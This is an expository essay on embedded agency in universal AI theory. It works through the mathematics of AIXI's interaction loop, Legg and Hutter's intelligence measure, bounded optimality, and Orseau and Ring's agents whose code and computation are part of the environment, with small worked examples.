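# Embedded agents and Hutter's interaction loop: what changes when the environment computes and can modify the agent

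## What is Hutter's interaction loop, and in what sense does it put the agent outside the world?

An embedded agent is an agent that is part of the environment it acts on. Its program, memory and hardware belong to that environment, which can damage or change them. People and robots are embedded agents. Much of the mathematics of decision-making uses a simpler picture, in which agent and environment are two separate processes that exchange signals. The best-known theory to use this picture is AIXI, a formal model of an ideally intelligent agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In 2011 and 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring started from AIXI's mathematics and moved the agent into the environment piece by piece, until no part of it remained outside. Optimal behaviour differs between the two pictures because of what the simpler one assumes.

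### One cycle of the loop

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) divides time into cycles. In each cycle the agent sends an action to the environment, and the environment returns a percept. A percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, uses the same scheme. Control engineers also use it, calling the agent the "controller" and the environment the "plant".

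The loop includes a reward because a designer can't assume that an arbitrary machine will understand a goal explained in words. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) compares this to training an animal with treats. The agent always tries to get more reward, but the environment determines what earns it, so a complete description of the environment also specifies the task.

Their example is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up, 0, 1 or 2, and keeps both 50-cent coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is $1 or nothing. With fair coins, a guess of 1 wins half the time and either other guess wins a quarter of the time, so the best strategy is always to guess 1. If the coins are biased so that each lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, 2 is the best guess. A player who doesn't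 know the bias has to learn it from the results.

In symbols, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $e_t$ the percept, made up of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The history before step $t$ is everything the two sides have exchanged so far:

$$h_{<t} = a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$$

The agent's policy, $\pi$, gives the probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ of each action after each possible history. The environment, $\mu$, gives the probability $\mu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ of each percept after that history and the latest action. Both may look back over the whole past. Neither needs to be random: a deterministic policy simply puts probability 1 on a single action. If the two interact for $m$ steps, the probability of the complete history is a product:

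$$\prod_{t=1}^{m} \pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})\;\mu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

Each step contributes one factor from the agent and one from the environment, and the two factors have nothing in common except the history.

Hutter also models the agent and environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. One shared tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and another carries percepts back. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, and Hutter specifies that these work tapes are "mutually inaccessible".

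### A prior over environments

If the agent knew $\mu$, it could calculate which actions to choose. Usually it does not, so it needs a way to weigh the candidate environments before it has any evidence. AIXI uses the universal prior, which goes back to work on predicting sequences that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

The idea behind it is Occam's razor: among the hypotheses that fit the data, prefer the simplest. Legg and Hutter point to the number puzzles in intelligence tests. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ fits the same four numbers and continues them with 58. To make "simplest" exact, they use Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity $K(\nu)$ of an environment $\nu$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and the environment's weight is

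$$w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Each extra bit halves the weight. If we wrote programs by tossing a fair coin for every bit, a particular ten-bit program would come up with probability $2^{-10}$, and a particular eleven-bit program half as often. Hutter's own definition weights every program by its length instead of using only the shortest one for each environment, but the two versions agree up to a constant factor.

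Averaging the predictions of all computable environments with these weights gives a mixture, $\xi$, which is what AIXI uses in place of the unknown $\mu$. It is not quite a probability distribution. It is a semimeasure, an assignment whose total may fall short of one. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define a semimeasure by the condition

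$$\nu(x) \;\ge\; \sum_{a}\nu(xa)$$

where $x$ is a string of symbols and $xa$ is the same string with one more symbol. For an ordinary probability the two sides are equal, because some next symbol has to come. Here they can differ, because the interaction may end. Take a program that prints 0110 and then computes for ever without printing anything more. It adds to the probability of sequences that begin with 0110, but to neither 01100 nor 01101, and its share goes missing. No algorithm can weed out all such programs in advance, since that would amount to solving the halting problem.

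The weights can also add up to less than one. No valid program for the machine is the beginning of another, so by Kraft's inequality the sum of $2^{-K}$ over all objects is at most 1. The shortfall does not affect the choice of action, because dividing every weight by the same total leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

A more serious problem is that program length depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter answer that switching from one universal machine to another changes complexities by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. This bound is reassuring after a long history, but much less so at the start, when a few bits can decide what the agent does. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's effort to tie intelligence to performance over many environments, but rejects Occam's razor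 itself as the motive for their formula.

### How AIXI chooses

AIXI picks the action with the highest expected total reward up to some final step $m$, its horizon, on the assumption that it will go on choosing in the same way:

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{t:m}\mid h_{<t},a_{t:m})$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. At the last step, for each action, the agent averages the total reward over the possible percepts, then takes the action with the highest average. This gives a value for every situation it might be in at step $m$. One step earlier it does the same with those values, and so on back to the present. Maximising and averaging have to alternate because the agent sees $e_t$ before it chooses $a_{t+1}$, and may choose differently for different percepts.

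Planning to the horizon matters whenever reward comes late. Hutter's example is a series of chess games with a reward of 1 for each win and no reward in between. An agent that maximised only its next reward would play very badly, even if it also got rewards for capturing pieces.

As percepts arrive, the weights change by Bayes' rule. In the notation of Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, the new weight of an environment is

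$$w(\nu \mid h_{1:t}) = w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}$$

An environment gains weight if it assigned the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it assigned a lower one. If it assigned the percept zero probability, its weight drops to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* likens the agent to an ideal scientist who starts with every possible environment and discards those that conflict with the data.

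### A worked example with two environments

Suppose there were only two possible environments, L with a complexity of 2 bits and R with a complexity of 3. (Real environments need longer programs, but small numbers keep the arithmetic easy.) The weights of L and R are 1/4 and 1/8, or 2/3 and 1/3 after normalising. The agent can press a left button or a right button. L gives a reward of 1 for pressing left and 0 for pressing right, and R does the opposite.

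Pressing left has an expected reward of 2/3 and pressing right 1/3, so the agent presses left. If the reward is 0, L is ruled out because it gave that percept probability zero. R then has weight 1, and the agent presses right from then on. The first move depends only on the prior. On a machine whose language made L two bits longer, L would start with weight 1/16 and R with 1/8, so the agent would press right first.

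One percept is rarely so decisive. Let L reward left with probability 3/4 and right with probability 1/4, and let R again do the opposite. The agent still starts with left, and the table gives its position before and after the first percept.

| After pressing left | Weight of L | Weight of R | Expected reward of left | Expected reward of right | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No percept yet | 2/3 | 1/3 | 7/12 | 5/12 | Left |
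| Reward 1 | 6/7 | 1/7 | 19/28 | 9/28 | Left |
| Reward 0 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 9/20 | 11/20 | Right |

For the bottom row, L assigned probability 1/4 to a reward of 0 and R assigned it 3/4, so the weights become 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 and 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. These normalise to 2/5 and 3/5, so a single reward of 0 is enough to outweigh L's one-bit advantage.

The same rule also makes the agent explore, without a separate instruction to do so. If the rewards are changed so that left gives 1/2 in both environments, while right gives 1 in R and 0 in L, then left is better with one step to go, because its expected reward is 1/2 against 1/3 for right. With three steps to go, always pressing left earns 3/2. Pressing right once reveals which environment the agent is in. With probability 1/3 it is in R and collects 1 three times, and with probability 2/3 it is in L and gets 0 once and then 1/2 twice. The expected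 total is 5/3, so the agent presses right first.

AIXI does all this with every computable environment at once, which no computer can do. $K$ is uncomputable, and Hutter notes that even his time-bounded version, AIXI*tl*, needs computation time of order $t \cdot 2^l$ to match every agent with programs of length $l$ and running time $t$. He proves stronger results for prediction than for action. The mixture's predictions converge to the true environment's probabilities if that environment is computable. But no universal agent, including AIXI, reaches the best achievable average reward in every environment, because one early action can shut the agent out of rewards it did not yet know about.

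### Legg's measure and Russell's limits

Legg and Hutter turned AIXI's formula into a yardstick. Instead of asking which policy is best, they ask how good any given policy is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, and $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. AIXI has the highest score by construction.

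To apply the measure to the two buttons, suppose payments are certain, the interaction lasts two steps, and each payment is 1/2 so that the total stays within 1. A policy of always pressing left earns 1 in L and 0 in R, and scores 1/4. Always pressing right scores 1/8. AIXI's policy is to press left first, then right if left did not pay. It earns 1 in L and 1/2 in R, so it scores 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16.

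When it covers the full set of environments, the measure favours agents that do well in many of them. Legg and Hutter think that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low because it excels in one fairly complex environment but fails to exploit trivial regularities in simple ones. They think a program that keeps a table of which action has led to reward after which observation would score higher. They infer both results from the formula, since nobody can compute $\Upsilon$. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes a practical test difficult.

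There is an obvious complaint about a standard that ignores the cost of thinking. An actual agent built to AIXI's definition, as Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), observe, would compute for ever and never act. Stuart Russell had already proposed a standard that avoids this, before AIXI existed. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), distinguish the agent function, which is the abstract mapping from percepts to actions, from the program that produces it on a particular machine $M$. The machine runs the program for one time step at a time. If the program has not reached a decision by then, the action for that step may be no action at all. Perfect rationality selects the best of all agent functions, including those that no program on $M$ could deliver in time. Bounded optimality selects the best program that $M$ can run:

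$$l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs for $M$, and $V$ is the expected value of running $l$ on $M$ over the set of environments $\mathbf{E}$.

Russell and Subramanian's example is tournament chess on a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory. No program on it plays perfectly against the clock. But the memory holds about 67 million bits, so the number of possible programs is finite, and at least one of them has the best expected results. They do not claim to know which, but they solve simpler cases, such as a mail-sorting machine that must decide on a letter before the next one arrives. In one case, the sorter can use procedures of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a known deadline of 6 seconds, the bounded-optimal program runs only the 5-second procedure.

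Bounded optimality brings the agent closer to a physical machine, because the world keeps changing while the agent thinks. But the loop is the same. The environment's next state still depends on its present state and the agent's action, and no term in the equations lets the environment read or write the agent's program or internal state.

### What the loop assumes

The separation between agent and environment comes down to four assumptions, each visible in the mathematics above.

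1. Nothing overwrites the policy. The same $\pi$ appears at every step of the product that gives the probability of a history. Behaviour can change a great deal as the history grows, but the rule that turns histories into actions stays the same.
2. The memory of the history is perfect. At step $t$ the policy receives $h_{<t}$ complete and without errors. An observation may be misleading when it arrives, but the agent never loses or misremembers it afterwards.
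3. The agent's computation costs the environment nothing. The percept depends on which action the agent took, and not on how long the agent thought or what machine it used. It draws no power from the environment and takes up no space there.
4. All influence passes through actions and percepts. The environment cannot reach the agent's work tape, and the agent cannot affect the environment merely by computing.

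Hutter openly acknowledges that his theory ignores computation time, and he regards this assumption as the source of its elegance. For example, AIXI has very little to learn to decrypt a message if it is given the public key, because a short program can decrypt the message by searching for the key's prime factors. The search would take an extremely long time, but the theory ignores this because it measures learning only in cycles of interaction.

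Legg's measure keeps all four assumptions. Bounded optimality relaxes the assumption about computation, since thinking takes time, and part of the one about memory, since a finite machine cannot store an endless history. An agent may rewrite itself and still remain outside the world. Orseau and Ring combine Legg's measure with Russell's limits in an agent that outputs, along with each action, the policy it will use at the next step. The environment in that model still responds only to the actions, not the policies. The separation breaks down only when they let the environment change the agent's code and memory, and then have it run the agent too.

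Wyeth and Hutter call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct substances. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him. What he sees on the screen can mislead him, and he can lose or have his character deleted, but nothing that happens in the game rewires his brain or changes his memory of the previous level.

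Hutter's loop keeps the policy outside the environment, even though he describes AIXI as "embedded in an arbitrary unknown environment". He also discusses robots whose batteries run flat, after which they receive no more reward. The loop can describe a robot's body and its flat battery as part of the environment, but in the comparison, that body corresponds to the character on the screen. Whatever happens to the body, the policy continues to receive percepts and choose actions, even if the rewards are all zero from then on.

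AIXI's beliefs have the same limit as the model. Every hypothesis in its mixture is a rule for which percepts follow which actions, so AIXI can learn from experience that an action leads to poor rewards, but not that the action would change the program it uses to evaluate rewards. Orseau and Ring see a practical danger in this, because an agent unaware that something outside it might alter its computer or memory may tend towards highly risky behaviour.

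## What changes when the environment can rewrite the agent?

Orseau and Ring start with an agent that has limited resources and can rewrite itself, based on their combination of Legg's measure with Russell's bounded optimality. They then move the agent's code and memory into the environment, where something other than the agent can also rewrite them.

### An agent that chooses its own successor

The combined agent runs on a machine that allows it $\tilde t$ units of computation per step and $\tilde l$ bits of storage, which hold both its source code and everything it remembers. At step $t$, the current program $\pi_t$ reads the latest percept and outputs an action $a_t$ and the program $\pi_{t+1}$ that will run at the next step. If $\pi_t$ runs out of time or space, the machine outputs default values instead.

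Orseau and Ring write $o_t$ for the whole percept. With $h_{<t}$ for the history, as before, the value of a program is

$$V(\pi_t, h_{<t}) := \sum_{\langle a_t,\pi_{t+1}\rangle} \pi_t(\langle a_t,\pi_{t+1}\rangle \mid o_{t-1}) \sum_{o_t} \rho(o_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(h_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, h_{1:t})\big]$$

The outer sum covers the pairs that the program might output, and the inner sum covers the percepts that might follow. The environment, $\rho$, can be a mixture of many candidate environments. Orseau and Ring suggest thinking of it as a universal prior adjusted for what we already know about the world. The function $u$ replaces the reward and gives each history a utility between 0 and 1. The weight $\gamma_t$ sets how much step $t$ counts, and these weights add up to 1. The last term is the value of what follows under $\pi_{t+1}$. The optimal agent is the initial program $\pi_1$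 with the highest value within the limits.

AIXI receives the complete history at every step, but $\pi_t$ receives only the latest percept, so anything it will need later must be stored in its successor. Suppose an agent does not know which of two buttons gives reward. Its first program presses left and specifies a successor that will press left again if left gave reward, and right if it did not. That successor then specifies either a program that always presses left or one that always presses right. By the third step the agent has no separate record of its first reward, but its code depends on what that reward was. Learning and self-modification are the same operation in this model, because both change the same $\tilde l$ bits.

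No algorithm can find the best $\pi_1$ in general, although that program would itself run within the limits. Because $\rho$ does not depend on the programs, the agent fully controls its successor.

### Moving the code into the environment

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau let an environment read and write an agent's program. They fixed the initial program as a planner modelled on AIXI and asked how it would behave. In 2012 they asked instead which initial program would be best.

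The space-embedded agent only proposes a successor. The environment receives the proposal and returns the program that will actually run next. An outside machine of unlimited speed then runs that program and delivers the complete result at once. Orseau and Ring set the limits $\tilde t$ and $\tilde l$ aside at this stage, so the agent's code may even be uncomputable, as AIXI's is. The optimal agent is again the best initial program, $\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1} V(\pi_1, h_{<1})$, where $h_{<1}$ is the empty history, and the value is now

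$$V(\pi_t, h_{<t}) := \sum_{a_t=\langle a'_t,\pi'_{t+1}\rangle} \pi_t(a_t \mid o'_{t-1}) \sum_{o_t=\langle o'_t,\pi_{t+1}\rangle} \rho(o_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(h_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, h_{1:t})\big]$$

- $a_t$ is everything the agent outputs: an ordinary action $a'_t$ and a proposed successor $\pi'_{t+1}$.
- $\pi_t(a_t \mid o'_{t-1})$ is the probability that the current program outputs this pair, given the last ordinary percept.
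- $o_t$ is everything the environment returns: an ordinary percept $o'_t$ and the installed program $\pi_{t+1}$.
- $\rho(o_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ is the probability of that percept and that program together, so it now covers what happens to the agent's code.
- $\gamma_t\,u(h_{1:t})$ is the weighted utility of the history up to this step.
- $V(\pi_{t+1}, h_{1:t})$ is the value of the future with the installed program in charge, whether or not the agent proposed it.

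This equation looks almost the same as the previous one, but $\pi_{t+1}$ has moved from the outer sum to the inner one. The proposal affects the future only through $\rho$. An environment might install every proposal unchanged, which recovers the self-modifying agent without its resource limits. It might also introduce errors, substitute its own program, or return an empty program, which would destroy the agent.

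AIXI's formula has a maximum at every future step because it assumes that AIXI will make each later choice. The equation above has no maximum inside it. Someone selects the best $\pi_1$ once, before the interaction starts, and from then on whichever program the environment has installed makes the choices.

A small example shows how this changes the best behaviour. Suppose there are two steps, each with weight 1/2, and three buttons. Left gives a utility of 1, right gives 3/4, and the third button gives 0. Each time the agent presses left, the environment has a probability of 1/2 of replacing the agent's program with one that always presses the third button. The table compares each plan's value if the agent's code is safe with its value if the environment can rewrite that code.

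| Plan | Code is safe | Environment can rewrite code |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then left | 1 | 3/4 |
| Left, then right | 7/8 | 11/16 |
| Right, then left | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| Right, then right | 3/4 | 3/4 |

For the top row, the first press contributes 1/2. The second press would contribute another 1/2, but the original program has only an even chance of still being there to make it, so the total is 3/4. The best program therefore presses right first and saves left for the last step, when being rewritten can no longer reduce its reward. A planner that knew the exact reward from each button, but assumed it would make the second choice itself, would press left first.

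Two assumptions behind Hutter's loop no longer hold, because the environment can overwrite the agent's policy and alter the agent's memory, which is part of the same code. The environment still doesn't limit the agent's computation, since the outside machine does all of it.

In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau defended the idea of an environment that can modify the agent. He argued that source code is easier to tamper with than a human brain, and he expected future general AI systems to face an enormous number of attempts to crack or modify them.

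### Why actions and observations drop out

In the equation, the ordinary action $a'_t$ and the proposal $\pi'_{t+1}$ appear separately only in the label under the outer sum, so we can treat the agent's whole output as one block of bits.

The percept can go as well. A camera image reaches a robot as a pattern of bits in its memory. If "the program" means the full contents of that memory, a program that contains the image is different from one that does not. An environment that can write to the memory has no need of a separate channel for percepts, because it can put the image directly into the next program. Its whole output $o_t$ then is the next program:

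$$V(\pi_t, h_{<t}) := \sum_{a_t}\pi_t(a_t)\sum_{o_t}\rho(o_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(h_{1:t}) + V(o_t, h_{1:t})\big]$$

The program no longer takes a percept as input, since $\pi_t$ already contains the last one. Orseau and Ring next write the environment's output as $\pi_{t+1}$ throughout, including in the history, which becomes a sequence of programs and actions:

$$V(\pi_t, a\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{a_t}\pi_t(a_t)\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi a_{1:t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(a\pi_{1:t}\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, a\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

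Actions go the same way. A robot moves its arm by setting certain bits that its motors respond to, so an action is also a change to memory that the environment can read. Renaming $a_t$ as $\pi'_t$ gives the last form:

$$V(\pi_t, \pi\pi'_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi'_t}\pi_t(\pi'_t)\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi\pi'_{1:t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi\pi'_{1:t}\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, \pi\pi'_{1:t})\big]$$

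Here $\pi\pi'_{1:t}$ records what the memory held at the start of each step and what the agent changed it to. The agent and the environment take turns rewriting a shared block of bits. The only technical requirement is that actions, percepts and programs use the same alphabet.

Some readers worried that the framework loses the essence of agency, which they took to be a matter of inputs and outputs. Orseau replied in the interview that it does cover things that are hardly agents, such as a stone, which ignores its inputs and always outputs the same value. He thought this was how the world is. If an AI system can copy itself and spread over many computers, it's hard to say where its inputs and outputs are. One drawback of this generality is that a camera image and a damaged memory cell enter the last equation in exactly the same way, so the notation doesn't distinguish information from damage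 to the agent.

### Predicting a change to one's own code

Because $\rho$ gives probabilities for the next program, it can express a hypothesis such as "the engineers will soon install new code so that the robot can use a better sensor". A program selected under that hypothesis could prepare for the update, for instance by storing its results in a form the new version can read. Orseau and Ring claim that AIXI, its time-bounded version and the Gödel machine cannot make such predictions "even in principle".

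The claim is clearly right about AIXI. AIXI might learn to predict what its sensors will report after the engineers' visit, but none of its hypotheses has a variable for its own program.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes how AIXI*tl*, the time-bounded version of AIXI, selects its actions. Before acting, it searches through all proofs up to a certain length and keeps the programs of at most $l$ bits that are proven never to overestimate their own expected reward. In each cycle, it runs all of these programs for up to $t$ steps and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest estimate. This selection procedure cannot change, however clever the programs are, and AIXI*tl* has no means of considering that someone might change it.

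The Gödel machine is a harder case, because Schmidhuber designed it to reason about its own code. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the environment and the machine's utility function. It looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than continuing unchanged. Continuing unchanged includes continuing the search, so such a proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting for another replacement. The machine rewrites itself only after it finds such a proof, and it may rewrite the proof searcher too.

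Schmidhuber gives an example of a Gödel machine that uses AIXI*tl* as its initial problem solver, in a world where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the most reward. AIXI*tl* would first complete its very long search through proofs, but the Gödel machine could find a short proof that it should abandon that search and start pressing the lever.

So the machine can predict the changes it makes to its own code. However, its hardware axioms describe how its internal state evolves except in one region reserved for inputs from the environment. In this design, the environment affects the machine through that region, and new code takes over only after a proof. Orseau and Ring add, however, that outsiders could submit new code through a special protocol, perhaps with a proof that it would do better, and the machine could check the proof and adopt the code. They call this a restricted form of external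 modification, since the machine still decides whether to adopt the code. It would not cover an engineer who overwrites the code without the machine's approval.

Schmidhuber's general set-up allows more than his detailed design, because the machine's next state may depend on the environment's state as well as its own. He also recommends treating the hardware as probabilistic, since every physical computer makes errors. He describes a machine that spends ten years of a hundred-year life building itself faster hardware. Someone could probably write axioms that assign a probability to engineers altering the code. The phrase "even in principle" is therefore fair to the machine he specified but too strong for his general set-up.

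Orseau also told Muehlhauser that the Gödel machine was not yet formal enough for anyone to say whether it works, and he thought its search would be extremely slow. Levin search, an older method that tries programs to see whether they produce a desired result, is already impractical. The Gödel machine has to search for a proof about each candidate instead of running it, which he thought might increase the search time from exponential to doubly exponential.

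### An environment that singles out one program

An environment that can read an agent's code can treat agents differently based on that code. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Such an environment only needs to store a copy of the agent's initial program, compare it at the start with the program of the agent it is interacting with, and then give a reward of 0 at every step if they match and 1 if they differ.

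Take any two agents, A and B. In the environment aimed at A, A earns nothing and B earns the maximum, and in the one aimed at B it is the other way round. More time to learn makes no difference to either result. It follows that no reinforcement learner is asymptotically as good as every other in all environments of this kind. A cannot escape by rewriting itself later, because the environment has already identified the program it started with. (If the environment compared the code afresh at each step, A could escape by changing a single bit.)

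Hutter's loop has a limit that looks similar. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and 1 forever after any other first action. The rewards there depend only on the first action, so every agent that starts with the same action receives the same rewards. But an environment that reads the agent's code can give different rewards to agents that behave identically. If we add a meaningless comment to A's program, the new agent acts exactly as A would in every situation, yet it receives 1 at each step where A receives 0. A's failure is therefore no evidence that it reasons badly, since no different choice of actions would have helped.

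Environments that respond to what an agent would do fall between these two cases. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) let the environment simulate the agent, but require it to treat all programs that compute the same policy alike. The agent's hypothetical choices can therefore affect its reward, but comments in its code can't. One of their environments checks what the agent would do after an action that it never takes. Two agents that always behave the same way in practice can get different rewards there, because they would behave differently after that action.

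Alexander and colleagues also tested standard learning programs in such environments. In one game, a button appears on a quarter of the turns, and the agent's reward is 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. On the other turns, the environment simulates the agent to determine whether it would push a button if there were one, and the reward is −1 if it would and 1 if it would not. Always pushing gives an average reward of −0.5 a turn, and never pushing gives +0.5. After 100,000 steps, four standard algorithms averaged between −0.24 and −0.50. Here a low score does indicate a weakness, since a different policy would have done better, but the agents could not detect that their rewards on turns without a button depended on what they would do if there were one.

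The argument about A and B rules out defining the most intelligent agent as one that does at least as well as every rival in every environment. It does not affect weaker standards that judge an agent by the options it still has. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent for the ordinary loop that eventually does as well as it can from whatever situation it is in, provided the environment is computable and the agent plans over a bounded horizon. Once an environment has identified A and will give it no reward, A meets that standard whatever it does. The same paper notes that an agent that kills itself at the first step would also meet it.

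The argument also doesn't rule out a weighted average such as Legg's. Alexander and colleagues use the same formula to define one for their larger set of environments, and Orseau and Ring's value $V$ is an average over the environments in $\rho$. The hostile environment's effect on an average depends on its weight. To recognise A, the environment has to contain a description of A, so its complexity is at least about $K(A)$ bits. If A's shortest description takes 1,000 bits, the environment's weight is around $2^{-1000}$, up to a constant factor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score on Legg's measure. The environment aimed at an agent would then hardly affect the score of an agent with long code, though it could considerably affect that of a very simple agent.

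This estimate assumes a reasonable universal machine, and Leike and Hutter show how strongly it depends on that assumption. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, they can choose the prior so that the environment aimed at AIXI's first action has weight at least $1-\varepsilon$. AIXI then scores at most $\varepsilon$, while the best agent scores at least $1-\varepsilon$. The same construction would work with an environment that reads code. A weighted score still exists in both settings, but it ranks agents only relative to a choice of prior, even when the agent's code is outside the environment.

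## What changes when the environment also runs the agent's computation?

The space-embedded agent still depends on an outside machine of unlimited speed. Orseau and Ring remove that machine in the last step of their construction. The computer that runs the agent is now part of the environment, and the agent gets only as much computation as that part provides. They call the result a space-time-embedded agent.

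In Orseau and Ring's model, the physics of the environment runs the agent's program. Sharing a computer is not enough for this. If a programmer simulates a robot and its room as two separate programs on the same laptop, nothing in the simulated room can affect the robot's program.

### From two sets of probabilities to one

In the last equation for the space-embedded agent, the agent changes the shared block of bits from $\pi_t$ to $\pi'_t$, and the environment then changes $\pi'_t$ to $\pi_{t+1}$. The agent's turn contributes the factor $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$. In this factor, the bits $\pi_t$ serve as a rule, because the outside machine reads them as a program and determines how probable each output is.

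Without the outside machine, the environment has to supply these probabilities too. Orseau and Ring write them as $\rho'$:

$$V(\pi\pi'_{<t}\pi_t) := \sum_{\pi'_t}\rho'(\pi'_t \mid \pi\pi'_{<t}\pi_t)\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi\pi'_{1:t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi\pi'_{1:t}\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi\pi'_{1:t}\pi_{t+1})\big]$$

The bits $\pi_t$ now appear only to the right of the vertical bar, as part of the situation from which the environment continues. They are data, and they work as a program only if something in the environment executes them. The same bits that produce a calculation in the memory of a running computer do almost nothing on a disc in a drawer.

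If $\rho'$ executed every program perfectly, it would equal $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$, giving the earlier equation again, so the space-embedded agent is a special case of this one. To run an agent with uncomputable code, such as AIXI, the environment would also have to be uncomputable.

Both factors now describe the environment, so we can multiply them:

$$\rho''(\pi'_t\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi\pi'_{<t}\pi_t) = \rho'(\pi'_t \mid \pi\pi'_{<t}\pi_t)\;\rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi\pi'_{1:t})$$

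For example, if a calculation has a probability of 0.8 of producing a certain $\pi'_t$, and the environment then has a probability of 0.5 of producing a certain $\pi_{t+1}$, the pair has a probability of 0.4. The two sums become one:

$$V(\pi\pi'_{<t}\pi_t) := \sum_{\pi'_t\pi_{t+1}}\rho''(\pi'_t\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi\pi'_{<t}\pi_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi\pi'_{1:t}\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi\pi'_{1:t}\pi_{t+1})\big]$$

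A single process now produces both members of the pair, so there is little reason to keep them apart. Orseau and Ring rename the pair as one new state of the block, shift the numbering to match, and write $\rho$ again for the combined probabilities. This gives the value of the space-time-embedded agent:

$$V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

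Here $\pi_{<t}$ is everything the block has held before step $t$. For each possible next content of the block, the equation adds the weighted utility at that step to the value of everything that follows, then averages these sums by probability. It has no separate term for an action, a percept or a policy's own probabilities. Someone chooses the initial bits $\pi_1$, and after that their value depends only on how the environment continues them. Orseau described the problem to Muehlhauser in much the same way, as finding which initial configuration of bits in a memory block somewhere in a realistic environment leads to the best expected future.

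The recursion can also be unrolled. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, assumes that utility depends only on the current state, and writes the value as a plain expected sum:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_\rho\Big[\sum_t \gamma_t\,u(\pi_t)\Big]$$

AIXI's formula does not flatten like this, because maximising and averaging alternate in it.

### What happens to the limits on time and length

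The self-modifying agent had a limit of $\tilde t$ units of computation per step, which someone had to choose when setting up the problem. That parameter is now unnecessary because the speed of the agent's processor is part of the environment and already affects $\rho$. The model also doesn't need a default action for a program that runs late. If a chess program takes ten steps to find a move, the block holds a half-finished calculation for nine steps while the chess clock keeps running.

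A limit on length remains, but only for the initial program:

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

where $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits. Orseau and Ring add it because nothing is yet known about the environment at the start, and the best program might then be infinitely long. They interpret $\tilde l$ as the largest number of bits that the programmers are prepared to write. From the second step onwards the environment determines what the block holds, so the agent may outgrow $\tilde l$ if it finds more memory, or shrink if it loses some.

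Hibbard (2014) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that a finite environment would need no such limit, because it has room for only finitely many initial programs, and one of them must be at least as good as all the others.

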